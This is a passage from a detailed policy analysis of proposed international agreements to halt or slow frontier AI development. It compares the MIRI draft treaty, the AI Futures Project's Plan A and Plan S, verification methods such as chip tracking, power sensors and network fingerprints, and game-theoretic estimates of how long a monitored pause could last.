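The AI Futures Project also describes a longer halt, which it calls Plan S. Governments would ban compute-intensive AI research, so developers would train no new frontier models. In the project's preferred version, the halt lasts several years while governments plan a safe way forward, and then development resumes. Plan S needs less intrusive inspections than Plan A because inspectors only have to confirm that large-scale research has stopped, not read the algorithms. The project recommends Plan S to people who expect the deal to be stable and think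 stronger AI would add more danger than help. In the discussion under the project's announcement, one author says that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A".

In the same discussion, a commenter proposes restricting the supply of compute while letting research on methods continue. Developers would improve their methods only slowly, because they would have few chips for experiments. The commenter thinks this alone could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases, but does not say how many chips the world could make each year. Scher and colleagues consider a harsher version in which governments also take existing chips and factories out of use. A country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild, but in the meantime people would lose many useful services. Scher and colleagues decided to keep the chips in use and monitor them, but their draft lets the council cap yearly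 chip production, so members could tighten supply later without a new treaty.

Governments could also start with agreements on single dangers. As a possible first stage, Scher and colleagues describe a joint American and Chinese declaration that neither country will be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals or elections. The two governments could also agree on how to test openly released models for help with biological weapons. A 2024 understanding between the two countries about AI and nuclear weapons is a precedent, and their November 2026 pledge on military decisions is similar. Narrow terms can make a deal possible, as in the 1963 test-ban treaty, which left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect.

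| | MIRI draft | Plan A | Plan S | Limits on compute supply | Narrower deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Training, chip clusters and research | Capability, chips and the use of new methods | Large-scale AI research | Production of AI chips | Single dangerous uses |
| Level | 10²⁴ FLOP per run, 16 H100s outside declared sites | A ceiling that reaches top human level around 2035 | No new frontier models | No figure proposed | A ban or standard for each use |
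| Who joins | The United States and China, then as many others as possible | The United States and China, then others with little say | The United States and China, then others | Above all, countries that make chips | The United States and China |
| Still legal | Existing models and specialised AI | All AI below the ceiling, with safeguards | Existing models | Research on better methods | Nearly all development |
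| What members receive | Chips and security | AI, data centres and a share of the wealth | Time to plan | Time, with fewer chips | A lower risk of particular crises |
| End of limits | When alignment has a long record of success | Around 2040, if AI is aligned | After several years, or much later | After perhaps 15 to 30 years | None needed |

Narrower deals are the easiest to sign because neither side gives up its place in the race. For the same reason, they gain almost no time for alignment. They could still be useful if officials set up emergency hotlines through them and got used to exchanging information. But leaders might present such a deal as a solution and lose interest in limits on development.

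### How quickly a training limit goes out of date

Scher and colleagues estimate, based on a 2024 study, that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year as methods improve. Automated AI research may have sped up this progress since then. The table shows what would happen to their limits at the threefold rate if the research ban had no effect.

| Years after 2025 | Compute needed to match a 2025 model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP | Time that 16 H100s would take |
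|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 12 weeks |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² FLOP | 4 weeks |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² FLOP | 9 days |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ FLOP | 3 days |

After a little over four years, anyone could train a model of that ability without asking permission, on a cluster that nobody had to declare. If the research ban cut progress to 30 percent a year, reaching that point would take more than 17 years. So the training limit depends heavily on the research ban, which is much harder to enforce.

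The technical body that runs the treaty could lower the limits as methods improved, but either the United States or China could veto the change. The body's director could make an emergency cut alone, but it would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. A deadlock would weaken the treaty, because the limits would stay the same while methods kept improving. The drafters could avoid this by having the limits fall automatically each year unless both governments agreed to stop the fall.

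Commenters and researchers dispute how fast methods would improve under an agreement. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement says, without giving a source, that about 90 percent of progress in algorithms depends on large amounts of compute. If so, and if an agreement stopped all of that progress, the remaining 10 percent would take about 42 years to have the effect that the table shows after four. Another commenter, under *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, adds that sudden breakthroughs at low levels of compute have been rare. The transformer was one, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years of ordinary progress. A similar discovery during a halt could make the limits obsolete with very little warning.

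The MIRI draft is already out of date in another way. It mainly restricts training, because in August 2025 existing models did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues warned that if AI could do a substantial part of AI research, governments would have to control the running of models as well. Models now write most of the code at the leading laboratories, so a treaty signed today would probably need such controls from the start. Plan A includes them by allowing AI that does AI research to run only in the jointly monitored research centres. Ordinary uses such as chatbots and legal work run elsewhere with much more privacy.

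### Building data centres during a slowdown

Plan A slows progress in software but lets companies keep adding chips. It presents this as the safer way to make AI stronger, because a large model can reason in words that people can read, while a smaller model of equal ability might need to reason in strings of numbers that people can't understand. More chips also allow more alignment research and make any hidden project small by comparison.

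Forethought warns of a faster race if the agreement collapses, based on the AI Futures Project's own figures. These project that compute grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, and that each tenfold increase makes a rapid advance to superintelligence about five times as fast. An advance that would have taken a year in 2030 would therefore take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. The agreement also requires companies to publish new algorithms even when governments forbid their use, so a country that broke it could adopt all the forbidden algorithms at once.

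The AI Futures Project proposes that each country build its new data centres where its rival could quickly seize or destroy them, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, co-author Thomas Larsen thinks that building data centres makes sense only if hidden projects are a serious concern and both verification and the threat of destruction are reliable. Nobody has shown that either verification or the threat of destruction would work.

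Forethought would instead start by freezing the number of chips and letting software improve slowly. Better software would probably leak to hidden projects, and researchers might sooner face AI systems whose reasoning they can't read. But governments could still add chips later, and they would be very reluctant to destroy thousands of data centres once they had built them. While so much about verification remains unknown, this is a strong reason to begin with few new chips.

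### Banning research or publishing it

A ban on research restricts what scientists may say and teach, and Scher and colleagues agree that such bans are normally a bad idea. American law has imposed some similar limits before. Since 1946, it has treated information about designing nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even outside government. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the rule violates freedom of speech. Until 1996 the United States also used arms-export rules to limit the spread of encryption.

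Scher and colleagues reply that the ban could be narrow, since perhaps 5,000 people do technical work at the top AI companies and only a few hundred may be essential. They also argue that without a ban, better methods would eventually make home computers dangerous, and governments might then want to monitor them. But the ban would affect more than a few hundred people, because many of the roughly 70,000 who attend the main AI conferences work on methods that could be useful for both specialised and general AI. Officials would have to decide which of these researchers' papers were legal.

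Plan A would instead publish nearly all frontier research, including code and experimental results, and keep only the weights and some data secret. The main purpose is to help governments make better decisions. If only the companies understand their models, officials have to take advice from the people they are regulating. Publication would also let many more researchers work on alignment, and it would remove much of the reason to race for better algorithms, since rivals would see each discovery at once. Gan's model supports a similar conclusion.

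The disadvantage is that hidden projects can read the research too. The AI Futures Project's rough guess is that 67 percent of progress in algorithms would leak to them under full publication. If researchers worked inside a secure area and auditors released edited reports, it expects 47 percent to leak, because people remember what they have seen. To cut the figure to 14 percent, governments would have to stop researchers from leaving the site or communicating with anyone outside. Full publication therefore adds less leakage than it seems to, because scientists would probably reject the restrictions needed to prevent most of it.

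Weights would be easier to protect, but the proposed safeguard looks weak. Research centres could send out only about a megabyte of data per second, but a thief could still extract a one-terabyte model in 12 days if nothing else used the connection. Astral Codex Ten says theft would take decades, but that would be true only of models hundreds of times larger. All outgoing data would also go into a public record, so anyone who disguised stolen weights as ordinary data would be publishing them.

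One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement wants to let only vetted researchers see advanced work, and to station Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. The commenter hopes to slow discovery itself, believing that a sufficiently efficient algorithm would be fatal once it was public. A second commenter objects that if both governments learned of such an algorithm, each could run it in secret, and the agreement would survive only if both were frightened enough to refrain. One of the scenario's authors is open to tighter restrictions if there is political will, but worries that they would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe.

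Requiring companies to share every discovery also gives them less reason to pay for safety research, just as it gives them less reason to pay for capabilities research. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* lists underfunded alignment among the plan's possible failures and says the plan doesn't discuss it enough. A state-led alignment programme could fill the gap, and the treaty could require each member to fund one.

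## Checking that each side complies

A government that agrees to hold back its AI developers will want to know whether its rival is doing the same. Inspectors would have to find the rival's AI chips, make sure they stay where the rival declared them, work out what they are doing, and check that banned research has stopped. Scher and Thiergart (2024) surveyed the available methods in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* and found that most still need years of development, but that physical access to data centres can often make up for missing technology. The table lists the main methods, roughly in the order an inspector would use them.

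| Method | Readiness | What the other side learns | How a cheat could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory and sales records | Usable now, if chipmakers cooperate | How many chips each owner has | Smuggling, or buying through front companies |
| Satellite images and electricity records | Usable now for large sites | Where those sites are | Small sites, or ordinary-looking buildings |
| Counts, seals and cameras | Usable now | The size and layout of each site | Hidden rooms |
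| Location checks on the chip | Software soon, tamper-proof chips later | The chip's rough position | Extracting the chip's secret key |
| Limits on connections between chips | Minor changes to existing equipment | Very little | Training methods that need less communication |
| Power and current sensors | Tested on single chips and in simulations | Possibly some details of the models | Disguised training, or a false baseline |
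| Network taps | A few months to a demonstration device | Fingerprints of the data | Messages hidden in a model's answers |
| Secure processors added to chips | Under two years to design and test one version | Little | Physical tampering |
| Re-running declared work | A few years | Little, if both sides trust the site that does it | False records that escape the sample |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Usable now | Whatever the witness knows | Loyal or frightened staff |

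### Finding the chips

Scher and Thiergart advise inspectors to follow chips from the factory rather than search for secret data centres. Few companies make the chips, while developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites that may each be too small to notice. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) roughly estimates that about three factories make the main processors for all advanced AI chips, so inspectors there could record every new chip that leaves.

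Chips already in use are harder to track. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites Epoch AI data that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. The data place another 1.1 million in China without identifying their owners, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't establish where it is, and Epoch AI has located only 15 percent of the chips, although it looked only for large sites. Inspectors would therefore keep a ledger that starts with the number of chips made and subtracts those they have counted or seen destroyed. The remainder would include broken chips and chips whose records were lost, as well as any hidden ones.

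Satellites can help find the missing chips if the chips are in large groups. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are unusual for a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same air-cooled equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit into a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten describe an automated classifier that detected every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample of satellite images and missed every smaller one. This is a single study, and intelligence agencies may do better.

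Electricity records can reveal a load that stays constant day and night, though cryptocurrency mines and refrigerated warehouses also draw power this way. Scher and colleagues point out that governments can share electricity data more readily than most intelligence. In a dispute, an accuser could therefore show its evidence without exposing a spy.

A government could probably hide a data centre in an ordinary industrial building. According to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), this would be easier than using the seabed or a mine, because deliveries and staff attract no attention. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. The MIRI draft requires members to declare clusters of more than 16 H100s, a threshold far below what satellites could detect. Inspectors would depend on sales records, domestic police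 and informants to enforce it. They could also ask suppliers of other specialised data-centre equipment for their records, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests.

### Keeping track of declared chips

Inspectors could begin counting chips and installing cameras immediately. They would also have to check the building, since a hidden room could hold a second cluster. This work is simple but intrusive, and a large country would have to admit foreign inspectors to many sites.

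A chip could instead report its own position. A server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. Replies to several servers narrow down the position. Delaying the reply can make the chip seem further away than it is, but not closer. *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that such a system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years.

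The United States may soon require companies to track advanced chips to stop smuggling. Under the Chip Security Act, which Congress was still considering in November 2026, companies would do this through inspections, company statements or signals from the chip. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Nvidia's representatives told Representative Bill Foster that the company could meet the requirement, although an industry association that includes Nvidia had called it "potentially infeasible". Nvidia has not confirmed Foster's account.

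Location checks good enough to catch smugglers might still fail against a government. If a state's engineers extracted the key from a chip, they could leave a device with that key at the declared site and move the chip elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart consider this the main security problem, and current chips are not tamper-proof enough to prevent it. Until they are, inspectors can use location checks to decide where to look, but will still need cameras.

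### Working out what the chips are doing

The MIRI draft lets people run existing models but not train large new ones, so inspectors have to tell the two apart. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. Their software used five-second recordings to distinguish training, running a model and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. Training stands out mainly because each step ends with an update to the weights, which briefly lowers the power draw.

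Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised the training in four ways and tested whether software could detect it under each disguise after being given examples of the other three. The software caught at least 99 percent of the training under three of the disguises. It caught only 48 to 88 percent under the fourth, which mixes small updates into ordinary use of the model, until they added a rule that checks for the dip in power. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, so even a cheat who escaped detection would be delayed.

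Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried the opposite approach on the same kind of chip. Kimpson's software learns what the permitted work looks like and flags everything else, so inspectors don't have to anticipate each way of disguising forbidden work. In the main test, it detected all 188 periods of hidden training, usually within about three seconds.

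But this approach depends on trustworthy recordings of the permitted work. Kimpson used one set of recordings to teach the software and another to set the alarm threshold. When the second set included an idle chip and the first did not, the software missed all 188 periods and raised no alarm on permitted work, so an inspector would have seen nothing wrong. An operator who secretly trained a model during the recordings could cause the same failure. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recordings and regularly run disguised training themselves to check that the alarm still worked.

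Putting a probe on every chip would be a huge job, so *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a single power meter for a whole site. The simulated meter detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs. The best disguise, which varied the amount of work in each step, escaped detection in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations but in at most 13 percent of day-long ones. In small experiments, this disguise increased the compute needed for training by 93 to 267 percent. Nobody has yet tried the method on a real data centre.

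All these sensors detect what kind of work the chips are doing, but the treaty limits how much they do. To measure the amount, inspectors could ask the owner to keep a record of everything the chips do and then re-run a random sample. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes how to do this without handing over secrets. Taps on the cables into and out of the data centre compute a short fingerprint of all the data passing through, and inspectors receive only the fingerprints. If inspectors later question a record, the owner has to supply data that match the fingerprint to a secure facility, which repeats the computation and reports whether the result agrees with the record.

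Nobody has built the device, and the design has a serious gap. AI models don't always give the same answer twice, and an operator could hide messages in the small variations. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a busy site with 200,000 chips could leak a one-terabyte model this way in under three days. Software that makes answers exactly repeatable would close most of the gap, and some developers already use it. The secure facility is a harder problem, because both governments have to trust it. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a scheme of this kind will probably be possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort.

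### Ruling out a large training run

Suppose a country declares a site with 10,000 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, and says that they only run existing models. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, give the chip's peak speed as 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If training achieves 40 percent of that speed and runs for 30 days without interruption, the largest run the site can complete is

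10,000 × 312 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 2.59 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is roughly what DeepSeek-V3 needed and about three times the MIRI draft's upper limit, which the site could reach in nine days.

The 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in the month. An inspector can rule out a banned run by confirming what the chips did for enough of those hours that too few remain for such a run. The table shows how many hours inspectors must confirm for each limit in the MIRI draft. The last column gives the number of randomly chosen records they must re-run for a 95 percent chance of finding a false one. That chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, where *p* is the share of records that are false and *k* is the number re-run. The calculation assumes that all records cover equal amounts of chip time and that re-running a false record always exposes it.

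| Limit in the MIRI draft | Chip-hours needed to reach it | Share of the month to confirm | Records to re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (new training banned above this) | 2.2 million | 69% | 9 |
| 10²³ FLOP (further training of an existing model banned above this) | 223,000 | 96.9% | 96 |
| 10²² FLOP (new training needs approval above this) | 22,300 | 99.7% | 968 |

A cautious inspector would assume that a cheater could run the chips at full speed, which raises the figure from 69 to 88 percent. Either way, a modest number of checks can expose a very large run, but detecting smaller violations requires almost complete records.

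The records are of little use unless the chip count is right. Another 3,100 A100s in a hidden room could complete a 10²⁴ run within the month, even if every record for the declared chips was true. The inspector must therefore first count the chips, search the building, and install cameras and a power meter that would reveal any additions. Even if inspectors confirm 90 percent of the chip-hours every month, the other 10 percent can add up to a 10²⁴ run in just over three months. One safeguard, included in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, is to wipe the chips' memory between jobs. The inspector must also be sure that the site isn't contributing to a larger run elsewhere.

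A power meter alone could not rule out the run. The energy that a chip uses per operation varies with the data and the number format, so an operator can do the declared work in a way that uses less energy and spend the energy saved on hidden work. Kimpson and colleagues estimate the most work that an operator could hide on an A100, and the table scales their results to 10,000 chips running for a month. The scaled figures are only a rough guide, because the study measured single chips.

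| What inspectors know | Hidden work they cannot exclude, as a share of the chip's 16-bit capacity | For the whole site |
|---|---|---|
| Power use, and the number format of the declared work | 116% | 9.4 × 10²⁴ operations |
| Also the energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it at a known clock speed | 34% | 2.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Also that hidden work would resemble real AI computing, on chips that stay warm | 5.9% | 4.8 × 10²³ |

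The first figure exceeds 100 percent because hidden work could use 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes twice as fast. These are upper bounds, but in an actual test the team hid work equal to 41 percent of capacity, which would be 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for the site. The hidden work falls below 10²⁴ operations only under the most demanding set of assumptions.

Limiting the connections between chips looks more promising. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. If each chip produces 2,000 tokens (pieces of words) a second at four bytes each, a group needs to send out only about one megabyte per second. To train a model with 100 billion parameters, the groups would have to exchange about 200 gigabytes at every step, which would take more than two days at that speed. A large run has many thousands of steps.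 A group working alone would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. An inspector could therefore rule out the largest runs by checking the cables, without seeing any data.

This would not stop smaller violations, since one group could reach 10²² FLOP in a week. Better methods could also weaken it. If developers learned to compress the exchanges a hundredfold, each would take about half an hour instead of two days. This is one reason the MIRI draft bans research on training across scattered sites.

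### Checking that banned research has stopped

Research is much harder to monitor than training. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study of the new methods behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of these methods with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Scher knows of no way to find all clusters of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips to test them. If inspectors review the code for all training on declared clusters, they can catch a covert team that tries to run its larger tests there.

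Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people are able to advance frontier AI, so inspectors could also interview many of them. Auditors could work full time inside the main companies, as American regulators have done at nuclear power plants since 1978. AI tools could scan the companies' code and report only suspected violations, which would protect other trade secrets. Inspectors would still need proof that the companies had submitted all their code.

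Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most effective ways to detect covert projects, and both already exist. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could offer similar rewards and asylum for informants' families. Even so, a closed state can hide a large programme for a long time, as the Soviet Union did with its biological weapons.

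A research ban could slow progress considerably even with imperfect checks, because most researchers and investors would obey the law. Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. If methods improved in proportion to effort, efficiency, which now triples each year, would grow by only 1 to 12 percent a year. Scher calls the estimate speculative, and it assumes that people do the research. Once AI can do most of it, a covert project would need chips and a copy of a capable model but hardly any staff who might talk. Inspectors would then have to check what models are being used for on declared chips, and secret data centres would be an even bigger gap in the checks. AI already writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, so governments that want to rely on interviews and informants should act soon.

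A government could also use the monitoring of researchers' computers to persecute critics, or suppress legitimate work because an official misunderstood it. Whistleblower schemes carry much less risk of either, which is another reason to start with them.

### Inspecting without exposing secrets

Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections can threaten security, and this applies to nearly every method here. An adversary could use a full list of data centres to choose targets, and a record of what the chips do could reveal a weapons project or a company's best methods. Friedman objects that each government would have to trust the other not to use inspections for spying.

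Inspectors faced a similar problem under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. They measured neutrons from the warheads to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes. The fingerprints of network traffic have the same purpose. The data centre's owner could watch everything the taps send to inspectors by splitting off some of the light from the optical fibre.

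Power sensors may expose more secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover a model's design and even its weights. Gargiulo and Kulp's software worked almost as well with 1/256 as many measurements, so inspectors could probably agree to a sensor that takes measurements less often and reveals less.

Military data centres are the hardest case, because a government may refuse to let anyone re-run even a sample of their work. An agreement can't simply exempt them, because at the speed assumed above, 1,000 unmonitored A100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about three months. A better compromise might be to limit the connections between chips at military sites. Inspectors would still need to enter the building, but they could check the cables without learning what the chips compute.

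### When the evidence is ambiguous

An alarm from Kimpson's software shows only that a chip did something its owner had not declared. The cause could be hidden training, a harmless program or a mistake in the paperwork. People have to decide which it is, and a leader who has staked a career on the agreement has reason to accept a weak excuse, while one who wants to leave has reason to reject even a valid explanation. Better sensors would not have prevented two earlier intelligence mistakes. The CIA discounted the calcium shipments from Bitterfeld because they contradicted its estimate of Soviet uranium, and American officials later read Iraqi obstruction as proof of weapons that did not exist.

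Officials who have investigated several false alarms might stop taking real ones seriously. Kimpson's software raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work on a single chip. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 a day. One alarm is too few for a reliable estimate, though, and inspectors could ignore isolated alarms because a large training run would set off many at once. The simulated site meter raised far fewer false alarms, about one per thousand day-long observations. But if only one site in a thousand was cheating on a given day, more than half of the meter's alarms would still come from honest sites.

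Governments could reduce this danger by agreeing on the response before the first alarm. The MIRI draft already requires members to switch off chips whose use inspectors cannot verify. If the agreement also set a deadline for explaining each alarm, the chips would shut down automatically when an explanation was late or inadequate, without anyone first having to accuse a rival of cheating. Honest operators would sometimes lose a few days of work, so the agreement might need a fund to compensate them. Someone would still have to judge whether an explanation was adequate, but officials who wanted to overlook a violation would have to approve switching the chips back on.

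## Responding to cheating and working out how long a pause can last

After a breakout, inspectors have to discover it, and the other government has to decide on a response and carry it out before the cheat gains a decisive advantage. The time available for all of this is the response window. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan estimates this window for a leading country and a rival six months behind. The window shrinks during a pause even if both countries comply, which limits how long an agreement can last.

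### Why a six-month lead can last a year

Suppose first that the leader pauses alone. Let *G* be the gap in capability when it stops, *a* the progress that the rival makes each month through its own research, and *d* the share of the remaining gap that it closes each month by copying. The rival starts at a speed of *a* + *d* × *G* and slows down as it runs out of things to copy. It draws level after

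*T* = ln(1 + *u*) / *d*

months, where *u* = *d* × *G* / *a* is the ratio of copying to own research at the start. The lead is shorter than this. If the rival was keeping pace before the pause, it was covering *a* + *d* × *G* a month, so the lead is *G* / (*a* + *d* × *G*) months. Dividing the catch-up time by the lead gives

*T* / lead = (1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) / *u*

The table applies the formula to a lead of six months.

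| Copying compared with own research (*u*) | Share of the gap copied each month (*d*) | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|
| No copying | 0% | 6 months |
| Equal | 8.3% | 8.3 months |
| 3.9 times as much | 13.3% | 12 months |
| 10 times as much | 15.2% | 15.8 months |

In the 12-month case, the rival closes 69 percent of the gap in the first six months. It needs another six months to close the remaining 31 percent because it has to do most of that through its own research.

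However, the 12 months is the AI Futures Project's assumption, and Gan calculates the amount of copying from it. In the full model, the rival's research also speeds up as its compute grows and its AI improves. At that model's copying rate of 10.6 percent of the gap per month, the simple formula would give about 16 months, but the acceleration shortens this to 12. If Chinese developers rely less on copying than the model assumes, an American pause could not last as long.

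A leader that slows down without stopping can stay ahead for longer. Once the rival catches up, it has nothing left to copy, so the leader only has to match the rival's own research from then on. In the model, 0.86 percent of the leader's compute is enough to do this. But the lead shrinks almost to nothing, leaving the leader no time to react if the rival does something unexpected.

### What it takes to deter a secret advance

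If both countries pause, the gap stays the same and the pause can last longer than a year. Most of the benefit comes from the extra time. In Gan's model, a joint pause of 12 months leaves a 27 percent probability of catastrophe, barely below the 29 percent for a leader that pauses alone. A joint pause of 24 months lowers the probability to 7 percent, and one of 36 months lowers it to 2.3 percent.

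Like the earlier figures, these assume that the first country to build AI that surpasses human experts also ends the danger from the other country's AI. If the other country goes on to build such AI too, the risk after a 24-month pause is 79 percent instead of 7. This is because the rival in the model learns about safety only half as fast as the leader, so its AI remains dangerous after the leader's has become fairly safe.

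Each country may still be tempted to cheat. Gan supposes that each values survival at 1 and sole control of advanced AI at another 4, which the two would split equally if both advance or both pause. The risk of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. The table shows what one country gets in each case.

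| | The other country pauses | The other country advances |
|---|---|---|
| This country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| This country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing whatever the other does, and both end up with 1.0. Monitoring changes this because a country that discovers a breakout in time can restart its own development, which cuts the cheat's payoff from 3.2 to 1.0. If inspectors make *m* findings a month on average and the response window is *w* months, they catch a cheat in time with probability 1 − e^(−*mw*). Cheating stops being worthwhile when

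*m* × *w* ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] = 0.383

With a 12-month window, inspectors need to catch only 32 percent of breakouts in time, and they can take 31 months on average to find one. A government might not accept such a low standard, because anyone who cheated anyway, through misjudgement or desperation, would succeed 68 percent of the time.

Closer monitoring would lower that figure, but Gan assumes that monitoring that produces *m* findings a month reduces each country's payoff by 27 × *m*. Cooperation is worth only 1.5 more than racing, so neither country would accept more than 1.5 / 27 = 0.056 findings a month. Even at that rate, about half of all breakouts would succeed at the start of the pause. Lowering the share to 10% would reduce each country's payoff by 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the agreement.

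The temptation to cheat also depends on how dangerous governments think AI is. If a country believed that its own unanswered breakout carried a risk of 34 percent instead of 20, cheating would yield 0.66 × 5 − 0.8 = 2.5, the same as complying, so it would have no reason to cheat even without monitoring. Better evidence about misalignment could therefore partly replace inspections, provided that both governments believed it.

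### Why the window shrinks

During a pause, both countries keep adding chips. In Gan's model, compute doubles every six months, which doubles a country's capacity for research every year. A secret project that starts later in the pause needs the same amount of research but can finish it faster. The leader therefore has less time to respond before the rival catches up, and adequate monitoring costs more.

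| Months into the pause | Response window | Average time inspectors can take to find a breakout | Cost of monitoring (cooperation gains 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 31 months | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 27 months | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 19 months | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months | 1.80 |

The cost reaches 1.5 at 18.9 months into the pause, when the window has shrunk to 6.89 months. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but the countries would rather race than pay for the inspections. A fixed deadline for detection would fail even sooner. Suppose the agreement requires inspectors to find any breakout within a year, which is just fast enough on the first day of the pause. If a country cheats at month 12 and inspectors find out ten months later, they have met the deadline, but the cheating country overtook the leader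 more than a month earlier.

The limit of 18.9 months moves a good deal when the assumptions change.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation pays |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, under inspection | 25.5 |
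| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The rival has as much compute as the leader and does not copy | Never |

Unlike the other figures, 31.8 months marks the point in the example's 36-month pause when less time remains than a cheat would need to catch up. After that, the leader will restart on schedule before a breakout can succeed, so deterrence no longer matters.

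Shared safety research helps because it lowers the risk of keeping to the agreement without changing the rewards of cheating. In the example, it cuts the risk under cooperation from 10 to 6.8 percent and adds more than six months to the pause. A state-led alignment programme in each country, written into the treaty and open to inspectors, could therefore lengthen the pause and make better use of it.

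Freezing the number of chips would go further. In this model, the window shrinks only because compute grows, so it would stay the same for as long as neither country added compute. This supports Forethought's proposal to begin a slowdown with a freeze. Plan A instead lets compute grow enormously and pauses for five years near the end, far longer than any limit in the table. According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, the plan would let the pause continue indefinitely if nobody had solved alignment. Such a long pause could work only if monitoring were much cheaper, or the temptation to cheat much weaker, than in Gan's example.

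### How far to trust the dates

Gan says that no evidence guides the values for survival and control, so the limits are not forecasts of how long a treaty would last. The limits also change when the game uses the same risks as the rest of the model. A race then carries an 80 percent risk at the start, so a leader that discovered a breakout would be better off waiting than racing. Its threat to restart is therefore not believable, and no amount of monitoring can deter cheating. After 6.1 months of joint safety research, a race is survivable enough to make the threat believable. Cooperation is then worthwhile until month 10.4, when monitoring becomes too expensive.

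A much smaller danger doesn't help either. If a full-speed race by one country carried a 25 percent risk instead of 75, the threat to restart would be believable from the first day, but avoiding a race would be worth less. Monitoring would be worth paying for only until month 0.1 at its baseline cost, or until month 5.3 at half that cost. An agreement of this kind is easiest to sustain when governments fear a race enough to pay for inspections, but not so much that they would let a cheat win rather than restart.

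The example also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that a country gains a decisive advantage as soon as its secret AI overtakes the paused frontier. If the rival cheats from the first day and the leader waits out all 36 months, the leader is still the first to reach AI that surpasses human experts, at month 39.6, because the rival has nobody left to copy once it is ahead. The rival's temporary lead would matter only if the rival could use it quickly, perhaps by disabling the leader's data centres. If the two countries are evenly matched, however, any secret advance puts one of them in front. If a lead worth 12 months of full-speed progress is decisive between equals, cooperation is worthwhile until month 12.4, but if a six-month lead is enough, cooperation is never worthwhile.

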